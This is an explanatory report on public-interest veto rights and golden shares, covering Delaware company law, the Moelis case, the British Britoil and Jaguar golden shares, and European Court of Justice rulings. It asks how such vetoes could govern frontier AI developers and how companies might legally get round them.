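# Public-interest veto rights over frontier AI developers, and how to keep them from being circumvented

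## Veto rights in companies, and the decisions frontier AI developers make

A public-interest veto is the right of a state, a trust or some other outside body to block a company's decision in order to protect the public. European governments kept such rights over oil companies, airports and telephone networks when they privatized them in the 1980s and 1990s, and the United States government took one over US Steel in 2025. Proposals from 2026 for government stakes in frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models or models close to them, raise the question of whether such vetoes could work there too. The answer depends partly on ordinary company law, because a veto is an exception to the usual rules on who makes a company's decisions.

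### Who decides in a company

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. Most shares carry votes, which shareholders use to elect a board of directors. The board appoints the managers and is accountable for what the company does. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the board manages the business "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the company's charter (Delaware Code, *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*). The charter, called the certificate of incorporation in Delaware and the articles in Britain, is the company's founding document and binds both the board and the shareholders.

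Shareholders can usually do little about a decision they dislike, but they can replace the directors who made it. Holders of a majority of the voting shares may remove directors with or without cause, with a few exceptions, such as boards whose members serve staggered terms. As the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains, only some major decisions, such as changing the charter or selling substantially all the company's assets, need shareholders' consent as well as the board's approval.

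The Delaware Code's *Subchapter V. Stock and Dividends* lets a company's charter create classes of shares with special voting powers. The charter may let one class elect particular directors, whom only that class can remove without cause. The special powers can also depend on something outside the charter, including "a determination or action by any person or body". So, in principle, a share's voting powers could take effect only if a regulator finds that an AI model has crossed a danger threshold.

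A veto is different from an economic stake or the power to appoint directors, but the three are easy to confuse because one person often has all of them. Ken Moelis, who founded the investment bank Moelis & Company, had all three. According to Vice Chancellor Laster's Delaware ruling in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (2024), he owned about 6.5% of the equity, cast 40.4% of the votes, and could name a majority of the board. The board also needed his prior consent for eighteen kinds of decision, from mergers to renaming the company.

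Shares, vetoes and board seats give their holders different powers. A government that owns a tenth of a company's shares but has no votes collects dividends and can't block decisions. A body with a veto and a single one-pound share can stop a merger even if it never receives a dividend. Appointed directors have access to the board's information and can initiate decisions as well as block them, but they owe duties of loyalty and care to the company and its stockholders, regardless of who appointed them.

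### Golden shares, purpose trusts and public benefit corporations

A golden share, or special share, gives its holder, usually a state, special rights such as a veto over named decisions, whatever the share's economic value. *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a briefing from the European Corporate Governance Institute, traces the rise of golden shares to the privatisations of the 1980s and 1990s, especially those of the Thatcher government in Britain. An early example is Britoil, an oil company in which that government held a golden share but chose not to use it.

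A veto's holder is the person or body entitled to use it. The decisions it covers are protected decisions, which the company may not carry out without the holder's consent or against its objection. The list of protected decisions can be quite short. In December 2024 EP Group offered the British government a golden share to secure its bid for Royal Mail, and King & Wood Mallesons' *Back to the future* describes approval rights over significant changes to Royal Mail's ownership, tax residency and headquarters.

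In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named people. A purpose trust has no named beneficiaries, and its trustees run it to advance a stated purpose. Without a beneficiary, nobody has an obvious reason to sue trustees who stray from that purpose. Delaware's statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, provides for an "enforcer", whom the trust document names or, failing that, a court appoints. Unless the document says otherwise, someone with only a general public interest in the purpose cannot ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, and the document may give one person the exclusive right to sue. The public may therefore be unable to enforce a trust set up for its benefit. A purpose trust can also own special shares. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which Morley, Berger and Simmerman wrote from their work as outside counsel to the AI developer Anthropic, describes a trust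 whose shares elect directors.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI and Anthropic both use this form, with further control structures on top. The form by itself is a weak constraint. According to the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the people the benefit is for, and their balancing decisions meet their legal duties if they were informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could have approved. Only shareholders who own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance (in a listed company, $2 million worth is enough if that is less). Directors can therefore sometimes put the public first, but no outsider can use the form to make them do so.

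### Where a veto can sit, and who can take it away

A veto needs a legal anchor, and the anchor largely settles who can remove it.

The charter is the strongest place for a veto inside a company. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* requires a board resolution and a majority of the outstanding voting shares to amend a charter. If the amendment would harm the special rights of one class, that class also votes separately. The holder of a golden share that forms its own class must therefore agree before the share can be abolished. Under Britain's *Companies Act 2006*, shareholders can change the articles by special resolution, which requires a majority of at least 75%, according to Inform Direct's *How to change a company's articles of association*. The articles can make a clause harder to change than that, but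 the agreement of every member, or a court order, can still undo it. Getting a veto into the charter is difficult because shareholders must vote for it or the board must already have authority to issue new kinds of share.

A contract is quicker, but the Moelis litigation shows that it has been much less certain. Moelis had his rights in an agreement with the company, signed the day before its shares began trading in 2014. Laster struck most of them down in February 2024 because an internal arrangement outside the charter could not take so much authority from the board. Most of the same terms would have been lawful in the charter, attached if necessary to "a single golden share".

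Delaware's legislature responded within six months. The new rule, section 122(18) in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter II. Powers*, lets a company agree with a current or prospective stockholder to obtain the consent of named "persons or bodies" before it acts. Jenner & Block's *Validity of Stockholder Agreements with Delaware Corporations* dates the rule to August 1, 2024. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's ruling, but only because the plaintiff had sued nearly nine years after the signing. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the court did not address whether the terms were valid on their face. The terms were "not void, but voidable", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Moelis Founder’s Veto Rights Restored by Delaware Top Court* (2026), so they stood unless someone challenged them in time.

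Even with the new section behind it, a contractual veto is weaker than one in the charter. The parties can agree to cancel it, and it ends on whatever terms they wrote. The charter also prevails if the two conflict, so shareholders might override the veto by amending the charter. Moelis's agreement reduced that risk by including any charter amendment among the eighteen decisions it protected.

When a statute creates a veto, the board and shareholders cannot remove it, even acting together. Germany's Volkswagen Law, for example, preserves a blocking minority for the State of Lower Saxony. The legislature can still repeal such a law, and a court can strike it down if it conflicts with higher law, which in the European Union has mostly meant the treaty rules on free movement of capital.

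Finally, a regulator can order a company to grant a veto right, or require one as a condition of approval. This usually happens through investment screening, in which a government reviews acquisitions on security grounds and may block them. According to ECGI, 24 of the EU's 27 member states had screening laws by the end of 2024. The authority that imposed the condition can lift it, perhaps under a different government, and a court may overturn it. A screening authority has leverage when a deal needs its approval, but a developer that never sells itself may never need that approval.

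### What a public body might want to block at an AI developer

The traditional concern is a sale or other change of control, since whoever controls the developer directs its models. Company law already requires formal steps for a merger, so a veto is fairly easy to add.

Transfers of model weights are harder to cover with a veto right. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A developer could sell them, license them to a partner or publish them for anyone to download, and it cannot recall them once they are published. The shareholder vote in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter X. Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* covers a sale, lease or exchange of "all or substantially all" of a company's assets. It may not cover giving someone a copy of the weights, because the company still owns everything it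 owned before.

A public body might also want to stop the training or deployment of a model above some risk threshold. The threshold could be based on the computing power used in training, or on what the finished model can do in tests. Deployment has to include use only inside the company, because a developer can use a model for its own research and software without selling access to anyone, and a veto over "release" would not cover that use.

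Shareholders don't vote on any of these decisions, which managers and the board make as part of daily business. A veto over training would therefore intrude much further on the board's authority than a veto over mergers, and the Moelis ruling illustrates the objection it would meet. Laster wrote that rewriting the founder's consent rights as vetoes would change nothing, quoting a law professor's remark that "the power to review is the power to decide". Putting the veto in the charter or a statute would remove most of the objection's legal force, but the practical worry about who is running the company would remain.

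Lastly, the developer might abandon its public purpose or its safety commitments. The purpose is easier to protect because it is in the charter. A board and a simple majority of shares can normally change it, even in a public benefit corporation, but a veto over charter amendments would let its holder block the change. Safety commitments tend to be in company policies, which the company can rewrite without a shareholder vote, so a veto covers them only if its terms include them.

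### Four ways round a veto

Circumvention means reaching the result that a veto exists to block by a route the veto does not cover.

One way to circumvent a veto is to move assets such as patents, contracts or model weights elsewhere, so that the holder has a veto only over what remains. Delaware requires no shareholder vote for a transfer to a wholly owned subsidiary unless the charter says so. The statute still counts that subsidiary's assets as the parent's, but only until an outsider owns any part of the subsidiary. A company can also hand over assets that secure a loan without a shareholder vote, provided they are worth no more than the debt being cleared. A charter clause on asset sales that took effect after July 2023 does not apply to such a handover unless it expressly says so. Careful drafting can narrow these gaps. The charter of Stream, a company whose case reached the Delaware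 Supreme Court, gave one class of shares a vote on disposing of substantially all its "assets or intellectual property", which explicitly covers the assets that are easiest to move.

A company can also restructure to get around a veto. Laster describes two Delaware cases about shareholders with a right to unpaid dividends. In 1936 the state's Supreme Court refused to let a company cancel that right by amending its charter, but in 1940 it let another company eliminate the same kind of right through a merger. Under the doctrine behind this, independent legal significance, courts judge each legal method by its own rules, even when another method would produce the same result. Someone with a veto over charter amendments therefore also needs a vote on mergers. Moelis's lawyers also guarded against the use of other entities to avoid his veto. The bank's business sat in a partnership below the listed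 company, and several of his consent rights expressly covered subsidiaries, controlled affiliates or the partnership agreement.

The company can also amend or dilute the right itself. A veto that consists of holding, say, 20% of the votes weakens when the company issues new shares to others. A right to appoint three directors out of five gives less control on a board of nine, which is presumably why Moelis's agreement capped the board at eleven. Delaware allows shares that the company may redeem at its option, and a golden share on those terms would last only as long as the company chose not to redeem it.

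The remaining way around a veto over a change of control is a licence-and-hire deal, in which a buyer licenses a firm's technology and hires its key staff without buying the firm. No shares change hands and no merger takes place, so the veto does not apply.

### Six questions to ask of any veto

These questions apply to a privatised airport as much as to an AI developer.

1. Who holds the veto? A minister, an agency, a trust and a founder will have different reasons for using it, and for leaving it alone.
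2. Which instrument anchors it: charter, contract, statute or regulator's order?
3. What triggers it? The list of protected decisions matters, and so does whether the company must get consent beforehand or the holder must object. Moelis's board could not so much as approve a plan for a listed step without him.
4. What can the holder see? A takeover bid is hard to hide. A training run, or a copy of the weights on a partner's servers, may be invisible from outside, and a right to refuse is then worth little without a right to be told.
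5. How fast must the holder act? Delaware shareholders get at least 20 days' notice before they vote on selling substantially all the assets. Copying a set of weights takes far less time than that.
6. What happens on breach? With a contract, the holder gets whatever remedies the law of that contract offers, which may come down to money after the event. A breach of the charter can put the transaction itself in doubt: Stream argued that an agreement transferring its pledged assets to creditors was invalid because the charter required a shareholder vote. Undoing a deal is some use when the asset is a factory. A buyer who hands back model weights may still have a copy.

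## Britoil: a British golden share the government chose not to use

In March 1982 Nigel Lawson, Margaret Thatcher's energy secretary, told Parliament why the government wanted a golden share in Britoil, a North Sea oil producer that he was preparing to privatise. In the debate, printed in Hansard as *memorandum and articles of association*, he said he wanted to prevent any "unacceptable change in the future control of the company", whatever the buyer's nationality. He also wanted to keep ministers out of commercial decisions, so the powers would take effect only if somebody tried to take control. He doubted that a government would ever need to use them, because their existence would be "the most formidable deterrent". Within six years BP had bought Britoil, with Lawson's agreement.

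### The standard clauses

By January 1988 the government held special shares in twelve companies. R. M. Bent, a Treasury official, summarised them for Lawson, by then Chancellor of the Exchequer. The summary is in Moore (1988), a file of Treasury papers that opens with a minute by another official, D. J. L. Moore.

Most of the golden shares had a face value of £1, and the company's articles set out their rights. The most common clause stopped any one person, or group acting together, from holding more than 15% of the company. It applied to all buyers because the Treaty of Rome let Britain single out foreign ones only for defence or strategic reasons, so only British Aerospace and Rolls-Royce specifically limited foreign holdings, to 15% in total. Bent pointed out that, under the general cap, several investors could each buy 15% and vote the same way without any agreement between them.

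Many of the shares also let the government veto large disposals, usually of assets that made up a quarter of the company's net assets or produced a quarter of its profits. Other restrictions were specific to one company. The government could stop the airports operator BAA, whose special share later went before the European Court of Justice, from selling certain airports, and the ferry company Sealink from selling a large part of its fleet. Rolls-Royce had to keep at least 75% of its directors British. Every special share gave its holder a veto over the creation of new special shares, so a company could not dilute the right by issuing a rival one.

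| Company | Limit on control | Veto over large disposals | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britoil | No cap; extra votes for the government during a bid | Yes | None |
| Enterprise Oil | No cap; extra votes for the government during a bid | No | End of 1988 |
| Jaguar | 15% for any one holder | Yes | End of 1990 |
| British Gas | 15% for any one holder | No | None |
| British Aerospace | 15% for all foreign holders together | No | None |
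| Rolls-Royce | 15% for all foreign holders together; 15% for any one holder until 1989 | Yes, including its nuclear business | None |

Shares marked "None" in the last column had no end date, but in most of these companies the minister could have the share redeemed for its face value at any time. Where a share had an end date, buyers could wait for it to pass, and ECGI describes a surge of takeovers in the water and electricity industries after their golden shares expired.

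### What the Britoil share could do

Britoil took over the oil-producing business of the state-owned British National Oil Corporation. The government sold 51% of Britoil in November 1982 and the rest in 1985, but kept the special share.

Britoil's articles let anyone buy its shares, unlike Jaguar's, but allowed the government to outvote the buyer. Under article 71B, the government could outvote all other shareholders on the appointment of directors if it had reasonable grounds to believe that somebody was trying to control the board. Under article 71C, once a bidder made a formal offer for more than half the shares, or acquired them, the government could outvote all other shareholders on any resolution and call a general meeting to propose its own. Article 92 left the running of the business to the directors alone, so a company could own most of Britoil and still not choose the people who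 ran it.

MPs criticised the golden share in 1982. Gordon Wilson, a Scottish Nationalist, called it little more than "a fig-leaf of protection", because a bidder could ask a court whether the government's grounds were "reasonable". Dickson Mabon, a former energy minister, objected that a minister could give up the share without Parliament's consent. Lawson replied that the government had "every intention of retaining it" and would tell the House first if that changed. Dick Douglas, a Labour MP, thought the power too strong and warned that a Labour government might take golden shares in the hundred largest companies and outvote everybody. The House then voted 278 to 219 against a clause that would have made the articles subject to Parliament's approval.

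### BP's bid

On 8 December 1987 BP bought 14.9% of Britoil and offered £3 a share for enough stock to reach 29.9%. Atlantic Richfield (Arco), an American oil company, then began buying at £3.50, and BP's offer failed. Arco had also agreed in principle to give Britoil most of its oil and gas interests outside the United States in return for more shares, which would have taken Arco's stake to as much as 49.9%. On 18 December BP announced it would bid £4.50 a share for all of Britoil.

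The Treasury responded the same day, saying that "in present circumstances" it would use its special share to stop any bidder from gaining control of Britoil's board. It repeated this on 23 December, after Britain's Panel on Takeovers and Mergers let the bid go ahead. NZPA-Reuter's *B.P. bid rejected*, a news agency report from that week, valued the bid at £2.27 billion and noted that the panel had never before dealt with a company with a golden share.

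The papers in Moore show that officials were much less confident in private. Government lawyers advised that even if BP owned every ordinary share, it could not force Britoil's directors to act solely in BP's interests. Sir Philip Shelbourne of Britoil told the Treasury on 7 January that the board would carry on until told to stop, but he thought a court might find it unreasonable to use the golden share against a sole owner.

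I. G. Kennington, who was advising the Treasury on the bid, was even more pessimistic. He expected the share to have little force unless some independent shareholders remained, though he thought it had some "nuisance value". He warned that if BP owned everything, Britoil's directors could sell all the assets to BP at a fair price, and the government "would be powerless to stop it". Bent's summary, dated the same day as Kennington's note, lists a veto over large disposals at Britoil, so the Treasury's own papers conflict on this point, which nobody tested.

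Nicholas Monck, a senior Treasury official, agreed that the government would be in a weak position against an owner with more than 90%. He suggested saying little in public about what would happen then, and admitted that this would involve "an element of (controlled) bluster". When MPs pressed Lawson on 11 January for a guarantee of Britoil's independence, he promised to use the share only "for so long as it is in the national interest to do so", according to Hansard (1988).

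The share probably helped BP in one way, by discouraging rival bidders. A colleague of Shelbourne's told the Treasury that it had clearly done so, and Britoil's board wanted the government to announce that it would remove the share in two or three years, to allow a proper auction. Kennington predicted that a strong statement from the government would put off Arco, which was foreign, more than BP. By 1 February Arco had agreed to sell BP its 24%, which gave BP nearly 54% of Britoil.

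According to Hansard (1988), Lawson told the Commons that day that "the possibility of an acceptable change in control" had existed from the beginning. He read out three passages from his 1982 speech to show that each contained the word "unacceptable". He quoted himself accurately, but in the same speech he had also said that it was important to protect Britoil's character "as an independent company", and Opposition MPs remembered that part. Three days later, on the advice of the Director General of Fair Trading, the trade secretary decided not to refer the takeover to the Monopolies and Mergers Commission.

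### The assurances and what became of them

Lawson announced the settlement on 23 February, by which time BP owned about 80% of Britoil. As Hansard (1988) reports, the government did not intend to use any of its special rights as long as BP kept a set of promises, which BP had set out in a letter of 32 paragraphs:

- BP would try to increase the recoverable reserves in Britoil's North Sea fields by at least 5%.
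- By 1990 it planned to spend £300 million to £325 million a year on exploration, compared with about £200 million for the two companies in 1988.
- Glasgow would become the headquarters for its British, Norwegian and Irish oil and gas production, and 50 to 75 senior staff would move to Scotland.
- Total employment in Aberdeen and Glasgow would not fall as a result of the takeover.
- The government and BP would agree on Britoil's chairman and on most of its non-executive directors, while BP would choose the chief executive and the other executives.

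John Smith, Labour's shadow chancellor, called this a "pathetic exercise in window dressing". Tam Dalyell pointed out that BP only "expects" to increase its support for Scottish universities. Alex Salmond said that the exploration budget for 1990 was smaller than what the two companies had spent in 1985. Lawson answered that the oil price had collapsed since then. Asked what would happen if BP broke its word, Lawson said that the government could use the special share to remove Britoil's entire board. He named no smaller penalty, and it seems unlikely that a minister would remove a board because a company had drilled too few wells.

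The government gave up the share in July 1990. Peter Morrison, the energy minister, said BP had done everything it promised (Hansard, 1990). He said that Britoil's reserves had risen by 24.5%, that BP's plans for the year included 87 wells, compared with 52 in 1988, and that it was confident of spending £310 million on exploration. He put the net gain in jobs at just over 500, although he accepted that there had been some losses, for example when BP withdrew from its supply base at Lerwick in Shetland.

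Critics disputed some of this, pointing out that BP's total of 87 wells included wells on Britoil acreage it had since sold, and that BP would operate only 39 of them itself. Morrison replied that BP had guaranteed the drilling of the others. Labour's Frank Dobson reminded him that the House of Commons Energy Committee was not convinced that BP had kept to the spirit of its promises on Scottish employment, and had recommended keeping the share for the time being. McGregor, who covered the dispute for the *Herald*, contrasted the committee's tone with the government's "considerably softer line".

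The promises on drilling and exploration also ran only to 1990. When an MP asked what powers the government would have if drilling fell in 1991, Morrison said that BP would be free to operate like any other international oil company. Ministers could not have sold the share to BP, because only a minister or the Treasury Solicitor, the government's lawyer, could hold it (Hansard, 1990). Morrison did inform Parliament first, as Lawson had promised, but he made his statement on a Friday, when many Scottish MPs were in their constituencies.

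### Jaguar and Ford

Jaguar's golden share was a better barrier to takeover than Britoil's. Jaguar's articles capped any one holder at 15%, so a bidder could not build up a majority and then negotiate. The government had to redeem the share at the end of 1990, but until then it could hold off a takeover by doing nothing.

In October 1989, while Ford was buying Jaguar's shares and Jaguar was negotiating with General Motors over a minority stake, the trade secretary, Nicholas Ridley, announced that he would lift the golden share's cap on shareholdings early if Jaguar's shareholders voted to remove it. Within days Ford had agreed to buy the company for about £1.6 billion. The golden share had fourteen months left to run and a clause that covered exactly this event, so the takeover went ahead because the minister chose not to use the share, not because it was badly drafted.

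### The shares still in force

The government still holds special shares in Rolls-Royce and in BAE Systems, British Aerospace's successor. The 15% limit on foreign ownership of both companies has loosened since 1988 and now applies to each foreign holder, or group of holders acting together, instead of to all foreign holders combined. Rolls-Royce's articles also still include clauses on disposals and the nationality of directors, which the company cannot change without the government's consent.

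These two probably survived because of defence. The state is a major customer of both companies and has security reasons to care who owns them. Those reasons remain, unlike the case for an independent Britoil. The clauses are also fairly easy to apply, because a company can count its foreign shareholders and check whether anyone holds 16%, but whether control was "unacceptable" depended on the judgement of the minister of the day.

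The Royal Mail golden share, agreed for EP Group's 2025 takeover, covers the location of the headquarters as well as ownership. At Britoil, Lawson had told Scottish MPs worried about the headquarters that its location was "a matter for the board", and he then had to bargain with BP to keep an important office in Glasgow. Royal Mail's foreign owner accepted the restriction as a condition of the deal, before it had control.

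### Did ministers lack the will, or was the share a bargaining chip?

Smith explained the Britoil outcome by arguing that BP had correctly judged that the government would not stand by its assurances. The record partly supports him. The Treasury twice said it would keep any bidder from controlling the board, but two months later it let BP pick the chief executive and all the other executive directors. The Jaguar case also lends his explanation some support.

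The government lacked the will to use its golden share, but the share's design was also a problem. If the government had used its votes to install an independent board at Britoil, it would have had to keep that board in place against an owner with most or all of the shares, perhaps for years and possibly in court. Its own advisers doubted that this could last. A 15% cap on shareholdings would instead have kept BP at roughly the stake it bought on the first day.

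Lawson explained that the share had "enabled the Government to secure from BP these wide-ranging, valuable and public assurances". The share did secure them, since BP had no other obvious reason to give the Treasury assurances about matters such as the location of its offices. Their value is less clear. BP beat its target for reserves almost five times over, which suggests that the target was easy, and an oil company that had just paid for North Sea fields would have explored them anyway. The firmest gains were the Glasgow headquarters and the commitment on Scottish jobs. In exchange, the government gave up Britoil's independence, which many MPs had understood the share was meant to protect.

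I think the bargaining interpretation describes what happened better, but it does little to defend the share as a veto. A minister who can block a deal can also trade permission for concessions, and Lawson had kept that option open by promising to stop only "unacceptable" buyers. A veto meant to protect one particular thing, such as a company's independence or a limit on what it may build, would need terms that name that thing and a holder with less freedom to bargain it away.

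The government's treatment of BP itself shows that it could block a shareholder without a golden share. When it sold its last large stake in BP in October 1987, it ended its special rights at BP's request. Since 1914, these had included directors who could veto any board resolution. The directors never used this veto, and a government lawyer doubted whether they could properly have blocked a resolution they believed was in the company's interests. The Kuwait Investment Office, an arm of the Kuwaiti state, then bought over 18% of BP, and the Treasury could at first do little but ask for reassurances. Competition law gave the government more power, and it accepted the Monopolies and Mergers Commission's recommendation that Kuwait cut its holding to 9.9% (Hansard, 1988).

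## The British airports case: the test Europe's court set for golden shares

Ministers gave up the Britoil share voluntarily, but in May 2003 the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled against the special share in BAA, which owned Heathrow and several other British airports. The Court gave 18 rulings on golden shares between 2000 and 2013, and ECGI counts only two arrangements that survived. The BAA ruling and two from June 2002, on French and Belgian energy companies, set most of the conditions an EU state must meet to keep a veto over a private company.

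### What the BAA share covered

The British Airports Authority owned and ran seven international airports until the government privatised it under the Airports Act 1986. The Act let a minister approve the new company's articles of association, with or without changes. The articles, adopted in 1987, created a £1 special share for the transport secretary. The German text of the European Court of Justice's 2003 ruling, *Kommission der Europäischen Gemeinschaften gegen Vereinigtes Königreich Grossbritannien und Nordirland*, sets out the share's terms.

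With a few permitted exceptions, nobody could hold shares carrying more than 15% of the votes. BAA also needed the minister's written consent to:

- dispose of a protected airport, or part of one, so that no company in the group ran it afterwards
- give up majority voting control of a subsidiary that owned one
- wind up BAA or such a subsidiary, except in some internal reorganisations
- change the clauses that created these rights.

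The drafters anticipated circumvention and defined "dispose" to include mortgaging an airport, granting rights over it and giving up possession, as well as selling it. BAA's directors also had to use their powers over subsidiaries to stop them from undermining the share. BAA therefore could not escape the veto by moving an airport into a subsidiary and then selling the subsidiary.

BAA needed consent only if its group stopped running the airport, so the same wording would not cover copying an AI developer's model weights.

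### The Commission's case and Britain's defence

The European Commission, which enforces the EU treaties, first wrote to Britain about BAA in February 1999 and sued two years later. It relied mainly on Article 56 of the EC Treaty, now Article 63 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which bans restrictions on capital movements between member states and between them and other countries. The Commission argued that the cap and the veto made BAA less attractive to investors from elsewhere in the EU, even though British investors faced the same rules. It also objected that the rules did not define the minister's grounds for refusing consent.

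Britain argued that BAA's articles were ordinary company law, under which British companies can issue several classes of shares with different rights, and that the special share was one such class. It said investors had bought the shares on offer, and EU law did not oblige a company to attach every right a buyer might want. Britain warned that if the Court could strike down this share, it could strike down any class with stronger votes than another, and shareholders could use the Treaty to renegotiate the terms on which they had bought.

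Britain also argued that, because BAA had no duty to sell any of its airports, a veto over a sale took nothing from a would-be buyer. Finally, it relied on *Keck and Mithouard*, a 1993 case in which the Court decided that national rules on how traders sell goods do not restrict trade if they affect domestic and imported goods alike.

### Why Britain lost

The Court held that BAA's restrictions did not come from the normal operation of company law. The Airports Act required a minister to approve the articles, and a minister had done so, so the state had acted as a public authority. Equal treatment was no defence, because the Treaty bans restrictions even when they do not discriminate. The UK could not rely on *Keck* either, because BAA's rules affected anyone who wanted to acquire a stake and so could keep investors out of the market.

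Britain expressly told the Court that it was not relying on any overriding public interest, so the judges never considered whether the need to keep airports open could justify the share. The sources do not explain this choice, but Britain may have been trying to protect its other special shares as well as the one in BAA. The government still held special shares in 25 companies, according to Hansard (2003), and winning on the company-law argument would have helped to protect them all. After the ruling, each department had to check its own shares against the judgment.

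In September 2003 the government announced that it would redeem the BAA share. The 15% cap stayed in the company's articles, and the Commission opened new proceedings over it, as its statement *Vrij verkeer van kapitaal* records. BAA's shareholders deleted the cap and the consent clause in July 2004. A cap in a company's articles can therefore outlast the golden share until someone amends the articles.

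### The test in six steps

The Court's wording varies from case to case, but a state that wants to keep a golden share has to get through six questions.

1. Does the share restrict the free movement of capital? The answer is nearly always yes. Any national measure counts if it is likely to limit share purchases or deter investors from other member states. In a case about the Dutch telecoms company KPN and the postal company TPG, the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2006), the judges reasoned that a minister's refusal could depress the share price. Even investors with no interest in running the company might therefore stay away.
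2. Does a public-interest reason justify the restriction? Public security can, but only against "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society", and a state cannot decide alone what qualifies. Other important public interests, such as a universal postal service, can also count.
3. Is the veto suitable? It has to help achieve the aim that the state has named.
4. Is it proportionate? Proportionality means that a restriction may go no further than its legitimate aim needs. A requirement of prior approval is hard to defend, because it fails if a declaration after the event would do the same job.
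5. Are the criteria precise, and do companies know them in advance? Investors should be able to tell in which circumstances the state will say no.
6. Can a court review each use? Everyone affected needs a legal remedy, and the state has to give reasons that a court can examine.

The Court treats precise criteria and judicial review as parts of proportionality, but they deserve separate steps because so many states fail on them. Spain's law on privatised companies, which the Court rejected on the same day as the BAA share, failed at different steps for different companies. According to the European Court of Justice's press release *The Court finds against the Spanish and United Kingdom rules* (2003), the law failed at the public-interest step for the tobacco company Tabacalera and the bank Argentaria because providing public services was not their purpose. The judges accepted that public security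 could matter at the oil company Repsol, the electricity company Endesa and the telecoms company Telefónica. Spain still lost on those three because officials had very broad discretion and investors could not know when they would refuse approval.

Spain and the Netherlands both lost even though they had limited their own powers. Spain's regime was due to last only ten years, and the Dutch government had agreed with KPN and TPG to use its shares only in certain circumstances and never to shield the companies from hostile bids. The share in TPG had a legitimate aim, keeping the universal postal service running, but it also covered decisions unrelated to that service. The Dutch state did not have to explain a refusal, which, according to the European Court of Justice, "makes any effective judicial review impossible".

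### Elf-Aquitaine: named assets without criteria

In December 1993 the French government converted one of its ordinary shares in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine into a golden share. The decree, described in the European Court of Justice's *Commission v France* (2002), gave the economy minister two main powers. An investor needed the minister's approval before its holding passed a tenth, a fifth or a third of the capital or votes. The minister could also oppose a decision to sell or pledge the majority of the capital in any of four named subsidiaries, including Elf-Gabon and Elf-Congo.

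France argued that because it had no significant oil reserves, it would have to requisition Elf's crude oil abroad in a serious crisis, and that it could do so only if the people who ran Elf stayed in France. The Court accepted that securing oil supplies was a legitimate aim, but it struck down both powers because the only limit on the minister was the decree's opening phrase, "In order to protect the national interest". Investors could not tell when the minister would approve a stake.

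The power over the subsidiaries is the more useful of the two for anyone drafting a veto. It named the assets it covered and let the minister object after Elf had made its decision, which is less intrusive than requiring prior approval. The judges still found it too broad, because no condition limited the grounds for objecting. In 1999 France had offered to require approval for large shareholdings only where they might disrupt petroleum supplies. The Commission thought this inadequate, and the decree that reached the Court did not include the change.

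France later created a golden share with a narrower purpose in the energy company ENGIE, the former Gaz de France. ENGIE's *Statuts* (2020) tie it to the continuity and security of France's energy supply. *Le renforcement des Golden Shares par la Loi Pacte* (Valsemey and Vialle, 2021) quotes the economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, telling the National Assembly in 2018 that the state could oppose any sale by ENGIE or its French subsidiaries of the gas pipelines and distribution assets in France.

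### The Belgian design

Belgium created its two golden shares by royal decree in June 1994, one in SNTC, which owned pipelines, and one in the gas company Distrigaz. The rules for both were essentially the same, and the European Court of Justice's *Commission v Belgium* (2002) quotes them in detail. The energy minister exercised the rights, but the state could transfer a share only with the legislature's prior approval.

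The minister could intervene in two ways. First, the company had to notify the minister before it sold the pipelines or other strategic assets, pledged them as security or changed their intended use. The minister then had 21 days to oppose the plan on the ground that it harmed "the national interest in the energy sector".

The other route ran through the boardroom:

1. The minister appointed two government representatives to the board, who could advise but not vote.
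2. If they thought a board decision conflicted with the country's energy policy guidelines, they had four working days to ask the minister to annul it. The period ran from the meeting. If the company had not properly invited them, it ran from the day they found out.
3. Their request suspended the decision.
4. The minister had eight working days to annul it. If the minister did nothing, the decision became final.

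Belgium told the Court that the minister had to give formal reasons for any intervention, and that a company could appeal to the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, and ask it for an interim order. By 1998, the minister had not used any of the rights to intervene.

The European Court of Justice upheld the design for several reasons. The company made its own decisions and needed nobody's approval beforehand. The minister had to act within strict time limits and could intervene only over strategic assets and related management decisions, and only if energy policy was under threat. A court could check the minister's reasons. The Commission had proposed long-term supply planning or a licensing system as milder alternatives, but the judges doubted these would allow a quick enough reaction in a crisis. They added that detailed rules for the whole sector might restrict companies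 more than a right of opposition in specific situations.

The Belgian and French texts differ less than the results suggest. "The national interest in the energy sector" is still a loose standard, and the Belgian decree left it to the minister to judge when a sale harmed it. Belgium also won partly because of what it told the Court about reasons and appeals, which the Commission did not contradict. Still, the Belgian minister had a subject, a deadline and published policy guidelines, while the French minister had only "the national interest". A judge could assess whether selling a particular pipeline threatened gas supplies, but could hardly assess whether an investor in Elf harmed the national interest.

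The Belgian model is still in use. Fluxys Belgium's *Information for investors and shareholders* lists one golden share among the gas network company's more than 70 million shares, and the state can use it if the company considers selling strategic infrastructure. In October 2025 the Belgian cabinet approved the appointment of government representatives to the company's board, according to news.belgium.be's *Benoeming van de regeringscommissarissen bij Elia en Fluxys* (2025).

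### What the case law reaches

The Treaty's ban on capital restrictions binds the EU's member states. It does not apply to a veto in a Delaware company's charter, whether an American trust or the American government holds the veto, even if Europeans own many of the shares. Britain has since left the EU, so the test no longer applies to the British government's remaining special shares in Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems, or to its newer one in Royal Mail.

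In the EU, the legal treatment of a veto depends heavily on who created it. Suppose the founders of an AI developer in Paris write a charter that lets a private trust block the sale of the company, with no public body involved. That looks like the normal operation of company law, which Britain argued unsuccessfully in the BAA case. The trust would probably not have to prove that its veto was proportionate, although these judgments leave open whether the Treaty could ever apply to a purely private arrangement. The founders' problems would instead be complying with national company law and persuading investors to accept the charter.

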